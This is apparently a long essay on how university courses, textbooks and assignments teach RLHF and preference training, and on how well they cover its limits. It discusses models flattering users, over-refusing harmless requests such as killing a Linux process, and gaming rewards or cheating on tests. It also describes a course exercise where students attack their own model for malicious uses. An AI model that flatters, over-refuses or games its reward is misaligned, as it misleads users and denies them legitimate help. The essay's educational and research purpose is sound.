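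Jurafsky and Martin contrast language models with HAL, whose attempt to kill the crew is a clear fictional example of alignment as a safety problem. They say that language models, unlike HAL, have no intentions or paranoia, but can still encourage people to hurt themselves, give wrong medical answers, abuse users and repeat stereotypes. These harms are milder than HAL's, and all of them are things a model writes. The chapter doesn't cover models that mislead their overseers or behave well only when watched, which would be closer to HAL.

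Jurafsky and Martin attribute both failures to predicting words being a different goal from meeting people's needs. They define model alignment as adjusting models to the human need for them to be "helpful and non-harmful". Few of the lecture decks open with as good an explanation. The undergraduate course that shortened the definition to "what we want them to do" dropped the separate mention of harm.

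Jurafsky and Martin return to harm under instruction tuning, where they describe how Bianchi and colleagues made safety training data. The researchers took harmful questions, such as how to poison food, from datasets, had a language model paraphrase them and write refusals, and checked the results by hand. The chapter then gives the result on 500 safety examples that Hashimoto teaches at Stanford. He and Jurafsky both co-wrote the study.

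The chapter doesn't mention that too many such examples caused needless refusals, so a student who had read only the textbook would see no reason to stop at 500.

### Judging answers without expertise

Jurafsky and Martin's chapter introduces preference training as a way to fix problems that remain after instruction tuning, including made-up facts and harmful outputs. They present it as an advantage that the judges need no expertise, because "we simply have to have an opinion about the end result". This is true for some tasks, since people who could not program a robot to do a backflip can still tell which of two backflips is better.

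It is less safe for factual answers, as the chapter's first example happens to show. A user has heard that garlic is a natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred answer says it can help but may make you stink. The rejected answer says garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. Both answers suggest that garlic helps, so the comparison can't teach a model whether it does. Neither mentions that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't treat.

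In the second example, the winning answer defines malaria and attributes the definition to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while the losing one is a statement that the model doesn't know what malaria is. Anyone would choose the first, but a labeler without expertise who doesn't check the source would choose it just as readily if the quotation were invented.

Casper and colleagues count people's inability to judge hard tasks among RLHF's fundamental problems, and in a study by Wen and colleagues, readers approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before. Jurafsky and Martin describe how easily people can judge a model's output, but that ease also makes the problem hard to notice, because people will always have an opinion about the output, even when they can't tell whether it is correct.

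### The penalty and the missing logarithm

Jurafsky and Martin explain the KL penalty as a way to prevent forgetting. Without it, they write, the model "will typically forget everything it learned during pretraining" as it learns to maximize reward. The Boston University lecturers give the same explanation, which has the same weakness in both sources.

The chapter comes closest to discussing overoptimization when it calls the reward model a "noisy surrogate" for the true reward. But as Gao and colleagues explained, random noise alone would only slow the improvement in true reward. The decline comes from consistent errors in the reward model, and a student would not guess that from the word "noisy".

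A misprint in the August 2025 draft adds to the difficulty. The full formula for the penalty multiplies $\beta$ by the ratio of the two models' probabilities and omits the logarithm. In the earlier example, where an answer has become 150 times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.2, the correct penalty is about 1 point, but the printed formula gives 0.2 × 150 = 30, which would outweigh almost any reward. Jurafsky and Martin restore the logarithm in a corrected copy that a lecturer posted as reading for a ninth lecture.

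### A heading with nothing under it

In both copies, there is no text under the heading "Limitations of Preference-Based Learning" or under the heading above it, on evaluating preference-trained models. The section on PPO contains only a placeholder, "coming soon" in the first copy and "TBD" in the second.

Jurafsky and Martin had planned a section on limits but had not written it, just as they had not written the section on the field's most famous algorithm, so the gap is weak evidence of what they consider important. But students who read these drafts got a full derivation of DPO and a list of three advantages over PPO, with no drawbacks.

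The chapter does explain well how to evaluate instruction tuning. Researchers hold some tasks out of training to test whether a model can follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 datasets, contains 25 on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Holding out only one of them would leave 24 similar datasets in the training data, so researchers sort the collection into 76 clusters and hold out a whole cluster at a time.

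This procedure measures capability on new tasks. A student who finishes the chapter knows how to do it properly but not how to test whether preference training has made a model more honest or only more convincing.

### Safety moves to chapter 1

The newest draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, dated 19 August 2026, has a new opening chapter in which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) raise safety within the first two pages. Their example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Users became so attached to it that some asked its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they talked to it. Jurafsky and Martin say that people often call such concerns about emotional attachment and privacy "safety or alignment", and promise to discuss them in Section 1.10.

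This is a third meaning of "alignment," alongside following the user's intent and controlling systems more capable than their overseers. It is closest to what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness. It also applies to a system that does exactly what its users want, as ELIZA did.

The chapter then describes the stages of training and presents preference alignment as a way to make a model less harmful and more helpful. In its sample comparison, a user asks how to embezzle money. One answer is a refusal, and the other begins with fake expense reports. This pair shows comparisons at their best because anyone can judge it. A student would learn more by seeing it next to the garlic comparison.

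Sycophancy appears in the new chapter too, where Jurafsky and Martin list it with overconfidence as a problem that linguists can help identify by analyzing conversations between people and models. Jurafsky has co-written research on sycophancy, so the mention fits the earlier pattern of teachers citing what they work on. The passage is about linguistic structure, not the training stages, and doesn't explain that labelers' choices can teach a model to agree with users.

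The website for Jurafsky and Martin's book lists chapter 8 as "Post-training". The listed title no longer includes the word "alignment", which Stanford's CS336 also dropped from two lecture titles, though the website may be using a short form. The order of the chapters matters more, because students assigned only chapter 8 would miss the discussion of safety in Section 1.10.

The website has slides for each of the first seven chapters but none for chapter 8. Lecturers who follow the book have to write or borrow slides on post-training, which may be one reason Stanford's CS224N slides are so widely reused.

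### Lambert's book and its chapter on over-optimization

Lambert, who builds open models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that the core of modern post-training was "born in the alignment field" (*5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*). He divides the history of post-training into three eras. Until about 2018, researchers learned to train on preferences in general. From 2019 to 2022, they worked out how to do so with language models, and since then they have followed ChatGPT's example.

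In the book's abstract, Lambert describes RLHF as a crucial tool for building the latest systems at scale. The word "alignment" appears there only in "direct alignment algorithms", the technical name for DPO and related methods. A prospective reader would take the book for an engineering manual, which most of it probably is.

Each version of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar reason for RLHF. The introduction says that it arose mainly as a way "to solve hard to specify problems". Christiano and colleagues gave the same reason in 2017 but tied it to safety. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert adds that nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want, so the data is a "proxy signal". This prepares students for the argument about overoptimization, the first half of which is that the target is a proxy.

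Lambert gives the limits of RLHF their own chapter, "Over-optimization", the fourteenth of the 17 main chapters listed. The fifteenth is "Regularization", the general term for techniques such as the KL penalty. One chapter in 17 is about 6% of the list, close to the 7% of Yang's CS224N lecture (five minutes) spent on the limits. Lambert therefore doesn't seem to give them a much larger share than Yang does, but the same share of a book contains much more explanation.

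The book also covers what preferences are and why anyone should expect them to improve models, questions that the lecture decks mostly skip. According to the publisher, Manning, chapter 10 draws on philosophy and economics to address them. Casper and colleagues doubt that a reward function can represent even one person's values, so these questions are part of the case against RLHF as well as the background to it.

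### One slide on four failures

Even students who watch only the first lecture of the free course Lambert launched in March 2026 see a slide on the limits of RLHF. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert quotes Goodhart's law and lists reward hacking, long-winded answers, sycophancy and over-refusal, which means turning down legitimate questions such as "how to kill a linux process" (how to stop a program).

The other teaching material rarely covers over-refusal. The Linux question is a short, clear example, because a model that has learned to avoid violent language will react to the word "kill". It also shows a drawback of adding safety data, whereas Jurafsky and Martin's chapter presents only the benefits.

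Lambert places the slide after introducing PPO, DPO and a simpler method that trains on the highest-scoring answers, and he calls over-optimization "a fundamental tension in all preference-based training". The slide's position and wording make clear that the limits also apply to DPO, whereas a student might conclude from the order of the 2026 CS224N deck that DPO removes them.

Lambert calls the KL penalty "the main defense", which fairly describes practice. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping, so it can't replace fresh human judgments.

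The second is that even a good reward model is "only correlated with real user satisfaction". If satisfaction is the true goal, sycophancy is hardly a failure, since flattered users are often satisfied. The thumbs-up data OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update had this defect. The bullet on sycophancy judges answers by accuracy, and an answer can satisfy a user without being accurate. A lecturer could start a good discussion by asking a class which standard the reward model is meant to approximate.

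### The same material in a single talk

On 11 March 2026, Lambert prepared a one-off talk for an audience in Quito from much the same slides. The talk omits the slide of caveats. It mentions over-optimization only in one table cell, as the main challenge for RLHF, and in the list of the book's chapters. The text does not mention sycophancy or over-refusal.

The table describes verifiable rewards as "exact", and another slide describes training on them as having "no proxy objective". Like Sharma's "Not easy to hack", these descriptions are accurate for a math problem with one right answer but not for much of programming, where models have learned to cheat on the tests.

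Lambert may have written the caveats after the talk, which describes the full course as still to come, but he included them when he had several lectures and left them out when he had one. Yang's two courses suggested that extra time did little to increase coverage of the limits. Lambert's case suggests the opposite, though each case reflects only one teacher's choices.

The talk does cover a debate about how much post-training matters. Lambert starts from *LIMA*, a 2023 paper arguing that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches them which format to answer in. His own "elicitation theory" is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. He says base models "determine the ceiling" and post-training's job has been to reach it.

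Lambert is thinking of useful abilities. But if post-training mostly determines which of a model's abilities users see, a model that has learned to refuse should also retain dangerous abilities, and a different prompt might bring them out. The research on jailbreaks in Hahn's Saarland seminar found much the same. The debate that Lambert presents as one about performance is therefore also about safety, which could be covered in one more slide.

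### The marks

The table grades the August 2025 chapter and Lambert's two presentations by the rules used for the lecture decks.

| Material | Reason for the methods | Harmful output | Overoptimization | Sycophancy | Open alignment problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurafsky and Martin, chapter 9, August 2025 | Explained, both senses | Explained | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Lambert, talk in Quito, 2026 | Explained, mostly narrow | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
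| Lambert, *Lecture 1*, 2026 | Explained, narrow sense | Named | Explained | Named | Named, barely |

The last grade is based on the remark about a fundamental tension, which a strict reader would count only under overoptimization. Sycophancy gets the grade "named" because the slide defines it without explaining how the labelers' choices produce it.

Jurafsky and Martin explain why a base model might harm someone, which Lambert largely takes for granted. Lambert explains how the remedy can fail, which their draft leaves blank, so a student would need both texts.

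### Room for a calculation

In a 75-minute lecture, an instructor can state that preference training amplifies small biases, but students seldom have time to calculate by how much. A textbook can include that calculation as an exercise. Jurafsky and Martin already give the necessary formulas and a typical range for $\beta$ of 0.1 to 0.01.

Suppose that labelers choose between two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user's mistaken opinion, and that they prefer the agreeable one 52% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is the log odds, $\log(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

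$$e^{0.08/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 2.2, and a model that used to agree with 10% of such mistakes now agrees with about 20%. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 3,000, and the model agrees with more than 99%. Real training rarely reaches the exact solution, and Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Still, a student who does the calculation will see how a preference too slight for any labeler to notice could dominate a model's behavior.

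Jurafsky and Martin have room for this in their chapter, which uses eight lines of algebra to derive the Bradley–Terry formula from the log odds after already stating it. They also added exercises to several chapters of the 2026 release, with suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Lambert's site also has a library of answers from models at successive stages of post-training. Students can compare the same model's answers before and after preference training and look for padding or flattery themselves.

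Books also go out of date. Lambert's changelog shows that he was adding material on over-optimization in January 2025, and in it he tells readers to expect fewer changes after April 2026, when the book was heading to print. Online drafts are easier to correct, as the missing logarithm shows, but if a lecturer posts a copy of one chapter, that copy won't include later changes.

### Which chapters students are told to read

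O'Connor used the August draft at UMass, and a course at the University of Padua uses the draft of 6 January 2026 as its textbook, according to its *Course syllabus*. Neither the August chapter nor the corrected copy had a section on limits for lecturers to assign.

Lambert's book has a chapter on over-optimization that is free to read, but the five readings that Stanford suggested for its 2026 post-training lecture include neither his book nor Jurafsky and Martin's. Students on that course who want to read about the limits of RLHF have to find the chapter themselves.

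## Assignments, exams and teachers' own reports

Assignments show what students had to do for marks, while slides and textbooks show what they could have learned about preference training. A student who spends a week getting DPO to run will probably remember that work better than a slide about DPO's limits. Exams seem to matter less in these courses. CS336 students at Stanford submit five programming assignments, and Colorado State University's *Course Outline* for its NLP course says there is no final exam.

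### The required part of the CS336 assignment

In 2024 the last assignment in Stanford's CS336 was entirely about alignment. Students annotated data for instruction tuning and then implemented RLHF "to align the model" (Stanford CS336, 2024). The next year Stanford renamed the assignment "Alignment and Reasoning RL", made mathematical reasoning the required part and put "safety alignment methods such as DPO" in an optional second part. It kept this arrangement in 2026. The course staff therefore describe preference training as a safety method, but students can pass without trying it.

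The required handout, Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025), starts from a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of high-school competition problems. Students measure the model's accuracy, then fine-tune it on solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, aiming for at least 15%. In expert iteration, they sample answers from their own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. Finally, they train with the reinforcement learning method GRPO and have to reach 25%.

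In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to each question, eight by default. A program gives an answer 1 point if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one of the eight answers is right, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the right answer's advantage is about 2.6. If seven are right, each has an advantage of only 0.38. Students compare this formula with a version that omits the division, because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

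The same arithmetic applies to cheating. If one answer in eight earned its point through a flaw in the checking program, training would reinforce it seven times as strongly as each correct answer to an easy question, so a rare trick could quickly become common. Students are unlikely to see this happen, because a math problem with one known answer gives a small model little to exploit.

No required task tests safety, and none is designed to show a reward going wrong. In the closest exercise, students read at least ten failed outputs and decide whether the model or the answer-checking program was at fault. They also plot the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its predictions are, to see it become more confident during training.

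Another task shows that a rising score can be misleading. Students train a model with an elaborate prompt that tells it to reason before answering, and its accuracy climbs. The staff warn that giving this model only the question yields about the accuracy that the elaborate prompt reaches after more than 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They chose the worse prompt because it shows clear gains quickly. Students later run both prompts and try to explain the difference, which is good practice in asking what a score measures.

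The assignment omits the KL penalty. The staff write that leaving it out saved memory and did not affect performance in their experiments. That is a reasonable choice when the reward is an exact check, but it means students never implement the usual defense against a flawed reward model. Of the handout's 66 points, 16 are for a leaderboard, where students get the highest accuracy they can in four hours on two GPUs.

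### The optional part

Students who choose the optional part do much more work on safety. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) gives the goal as a model that is better at "following user instructions (and refusing malicious ones)". Students test an 8-billion-parameter base model on factual knowledge, grade-school math, chat quality and safety. They fine-tune it on a large set of conversations mixed with safety examples and repeat the tests. They then train it further with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and test it again.

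After instruction tuning, each student also picks three malicious uses, tries to get their own model to help with them, and writes up the strategies and results. Before DPO, students read three comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness and say whether they agree with the labelers. This is the only task in either handout where they judge the human feedback itself. At the end, they look for an alignment tax by testing whether DPO has reduced the model's knowledge or mathematical ability.

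The two safety-score tests and the attacks are worth 12 of the supplement's 61 points. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a larger model judges to be safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The chat test would reveal a model that refused everything, but it might miss one that became slightly too cautious.

For chat quality, a larger model compares the student's model with GPT-4 Turbo, and students report the win rate with and without a correction for answer length. If DPO raised the uncorrected win rate from 10% to 20% but the corrected one only to 12%, most of the gain would have come from longer answers. The staff ask for both numbers but don't ask students to explain the gap. Adding that question would turn the exercise into a lesson on overoptimization.

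Students don't train a separate reward model, and their method of checking the reward implicit in DPO is flawed. In DPO, the reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Under the handout's rule, a comparison counts as correct if the preferred answer is the more probable of the two. Suppose the log probability of the preferred answer has risen from −130 to −120 and that of the rejected one has fallen from −95 to −100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are +1.0 and −0.5, so the model has learned the preference. The handout's rule still marks the comparison wrong, because −120 is lower than −100. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so the rule can mark a model wrong even when it has learned to prefer them. Students keep the version of the model that scores best on this measure.

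Instruction tuning alone takes an estimated 24 hours of GPU time, compared with about 52 for all the required experiments, which may help explain why this part is optional. Being optional has also made it easier to drop. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts the required part. Its staff tell students that they have not replicated the part on human preferences, but that students can follow it on Stanford's site.

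### Assignments in other courses

The default final project for CSE 5525 (2026) covers the limits of preference training more fully than the course's lecture deck. Students in teams of two or three fine-tune a model with about a billion parameters, train it further with DPO, and compare the two versions on instruction-following, safety, math and coding. They have to report changes in refusals, any loss of factual accuracy or variety, and robustness to adversarial prompts, and explain "what new failure modes" alignment introduces. Students can propose a different project, so not every student has to answer this.

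A correct, well-analyzed version of the basic project earns about 70% of the marks. The rest is for extensions, several of which directly concern overoptimization. Students can vary the strength of the KL penalty and see how refusals and variety change, add errors to the preference labels, or plot refusals against performance on ordinary tasks. The instructor gives full credit for negative results, so students have less reason to avoid looking for the point where training goes wrong than they would if they were marked on win rates.

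Colorado State University schedules a lecture on RLHF and one on DPO, followed by the last of its six programming assignments, "Reward Modeling". The schedule gives only the title, so the assignment could end with measuring the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, as most introductions to the subject do, or go on to optimize against the model and look for failures. In both cases, students build a reward model, which DPO leaves implicit. The lecture on ethical and social issues comes five days after the assignment is due.

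In a 2026 homework at National Taiwan University, students fine-tune an instruction-following model on grade-school math, then test it on both math and AILuminate, a safety benchmark that includes requests for chemical weapons disguised with hyphens. They have to raise the math score "while mitigating forgetting". Because the model has already had post-training, students can see whether training on harmless math weakens its refusals, a possibility few lecture decks mention. The slides for a 2025 homework at the same university introduce RLHF as a way to align models' values, using an ethical question with no standard answer as the example.

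Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* pair preference data with essays and other work that is easier to rank than to score, and verifiable rewards with math and code.

| Assignment | What students train | Test of safety | Check for a flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS336, required part | Math reasoning, with an answer checker | None | Reading failed outputs |
| CS336, optional part | Instruction tuning and DPO | Share of safe answers, attacks on the model | Win rate corrected for length |
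| CSE 5525, default project | Instruction tuning and DPO | Safety prompts, changes in refusals | Question on new failure modes, optional extensions |
| Colorado State, sixth assignment | A reward model | Title only | Title only |
| National Taiwan University, 2026 | Fine-tuning on math | AILuminate | Not the aim of the task |

Requiring an assignment on preference training doesn't guarantee that students learn the method's limits, but the best of these tasks are good enough for other courses to copy. CSE 5525 has the best question and CS336 has the best attack exercise. None of the publicly available tasks has students train a reward model and then make it fail.

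### What teachers have written about their courses

NLP teachers publish accounts of their courses at a regular workshop. The latest volume, *Proceedings of the Seventh Workshop on Teaching Natural Language Processing (TeachNLP 2026)*, edited by Aßenmacher, Biester and colleagues (2026), has 17 papers. Most of the abstracts concern large language models and two mention ethics, but none mentions RLHF, alignment or safety.

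Abstracts show what teachers think is new and worth telling colleagues, though a course can cover RLHF without its abstract mentioning it. Tikhonova, Chekalina and colleagues, who updated an open course on language models first described in 2024, write that teaching in the field is "increasingly centered on system building". They added document retrieval, agents that use tools, running models locally, longer contexts and models that handle images. Kyslyi and Bazdyrev describe a course at the Kyiv School of Economics, with 16 lectures and five practical assignments, that centers on modern language models and on working in Ukrainian.

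Paniv and Makovska of Ukrainian Catholic University mention "integrated ethics" in an undergraduate course taught in Ukrainian, meaning that ethics is taught throughout the course instead of in one lecture at the end. Nissim, Patti and Savoldi have spent four years developing a separate hands-on course on ethics in NLP. Either approach could cover the limits of preference training, but NLP ethics teachers have many other subjects to fit in, including bias and the treatment of annotators.

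Li, Liu and colleagues first taught an undergraduate course on discourse (how sentences fit together in longer texts) and text generation in autumn 2025. They argue that existing courses neglect the connection between the two. The course could be a natural place to discuss padded answers and sycophancy, which are patterns in whole responses rather than single sentences. The abstract mentions an independent survey of the course but gives no results.

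Only two of the abstracts give figures for students' opinions or learning. In one course, undergraduates used language models to write the code in seven labs and were graded mainly on their reflections on the concepts. Nineteen students rated it between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for engagement, learning and fairness. These ratings measure satisfaction, which can be high whether or not students understood the material. The approach would suit this subject, though, because teachers can still ask a student whose chatbot wrote the DPO loss why the win rate went up.

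Abraar, Dandekar and colleagues tested 58 people after ordinary video lectures and again after lectures with an AI tutor. Scores rose from 83.5 to 91.8 out of 100. Everyone had the ordinary lectures first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Still, the experiment shows a small team can test learning directly.

None of the 17 abstracts describes counting what syllabuses cover, surveying lecturers on why they cover it, or testing what students understand about preference training.

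### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could use standard methods from education research to find out what students are taught. Their sample would need to go beyond slides on open web pages, so they could draw institutions at random from national registers, which list every university, including small teaching colleges. They could then find every course whose catalogue entry covers language models and ask the lecturers for slides, readings, assignments and a recording of the lecture on post-training. Lecturers who care about safety may be more willing to reply, so the researchers should ask those who decline one short question about whether they cover the limits of RLHF.

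To estimate the share of courses that explain overoptimization to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

courses. Comparing two kinds of course takes more. If 20% of survey courses and 40% of specialized courses explained open alignment problems, a study would need about 80 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison earlier between nine survey courses and six specialized ones could not have done so.

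Recordings matter because slides leave out much of what lecturers say. Adding the transcript of Mu's 2023 lecture raised one of its five grades from "named" to "explained". If the researchers graded 30 courses from slides alone and again with transcripts, they could estimate how often a grade of "absent" based on slides is wrong, and correct the figures for the other courses.

Two people should grade every course on the five marks without seeing each other's grades.

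| | Second grader: absent | Second grader: named | Second grader: explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: absent** | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| **First grader: named** | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| **First grader: explained** | 0 | 6 | 28 |

They agree on 76 courses, but some of that agreement is luck. Each grader uses "absent" 36% of the time, "named" 30% and "explained" 34%, so two people grading at random in those proportions would agree on $0.36^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.34^2 = 33.5\%$ of the courses. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

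$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.335}{1 - 0.335} \approx 0.64$$

Researchers who code texts often want an agreement score of at least 0.8 and treat anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable. The graders here never differed by more than one grade, and a version of kappa that counts a one-grade difference as half a disagreement gives 0.74. They could discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the definition of "named" and grade a new batch.

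Sycophancy would be harder to grade consistently because so few lecturers explain it. Suppose each grader finds five courses out of 100 that do, but only two are on both lists. They agree on 94 courses, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37. Reporting the percentage without kappa would hide how often the graders disagree about which courses explain it, since six of the eight courses they listed are on only one list.

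The researchers should also test students, since they may not learn what a lecturer explains. Ten minutes would be enough for four questions.

- A reward model's score has risen steadily for a week of training. What can you conclude about the quality of the answers?
- The starting model already flatters users, and the reward model slightly favors flattery. Will the KL penalty prevent the trained model from flattering them more?
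- Labelers cannot tell whether a proof is correct. Would collecting ten times as many comparisons from them help?
- A user asks for a phishing email and the model writes a good one. Is the model aligned?

A good answer to the last question would distinguish alignment to user intent from alignment as a safety problem. Students would take the test at the beginning and end of the course. Half the class would get one version first and half the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the versions would not be mistaken for learning.

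The researchers should recruit many classes rather than many students from a few, because classmates share a lecturer and tend to give similar answers. If 10% of the variation in scores lay between classes, a sample made up of classes of 30 would need $1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$ times as many students to be as precise as a sample of unrelated students. Three hundred students from ten classes would then provide about as much information as 77 unrelated students.

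### An exercise that makes a reward model fail

Students can see overoptimization on paper before they train anything. Let $x$ be the length of an answer, in standard deviations above the average. Suppose readers like longer answers up to a point, so true quality is $x - 0.3x^2$, which peaks at about 1.7. The reward model, trained on comparisons between ordinary answers, has learned only that longer is better, so its score is $x$. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The table shows the average result compared with a single answer, with distance measured as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

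| Answers to choose from | Distance from the starting model | Gain in the reward model's score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The reward model's score keeps rising in the table as the number of answers increases, but quality peaks at around 16. A spreadsheet with random numbers gives the same result in a few minutes.

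Students can then try it with their own reward model, using a scaled-down version of Gao and colleagues' method. They take a large public reward model, treat its scores as the truth, and use it to label about 5,000 pairs of answers from a small language model. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that far fewer pairs would not be enough. Each student trains a small reward model on the labeled pairs, generates 256 answers to each of 200 new prompts, and uses the small reward model to pick the best of the first 4, 16, 64 and 256. A plot of both reward models' scores against distance should show the scores diverging. If the large model's score only levels off, a student can train a cruder reward model and see whether the peak appears sooner.

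At 200 tokens each, the answers total about 10 million tokens, a small job for one GPU compared with the 52 hours of required experiments in CS336. CSE 5525 already plans to provide a script for training a reward model, though only students who choose PPO need it. Colorado State's students already build a reward model.

Two additions would teach students more than the plot alone. They could exchange their winning answers from 16 and 256 samples with each other and judge them blind, since the large reward model may also have faults. They could also have the large model label new pairs drawn from the 256-sample winners, then retrain the small model on those labels and repeat the experiment. If the peak moves further out, they will have seen why developers keep collecting fresh comparisons during training.
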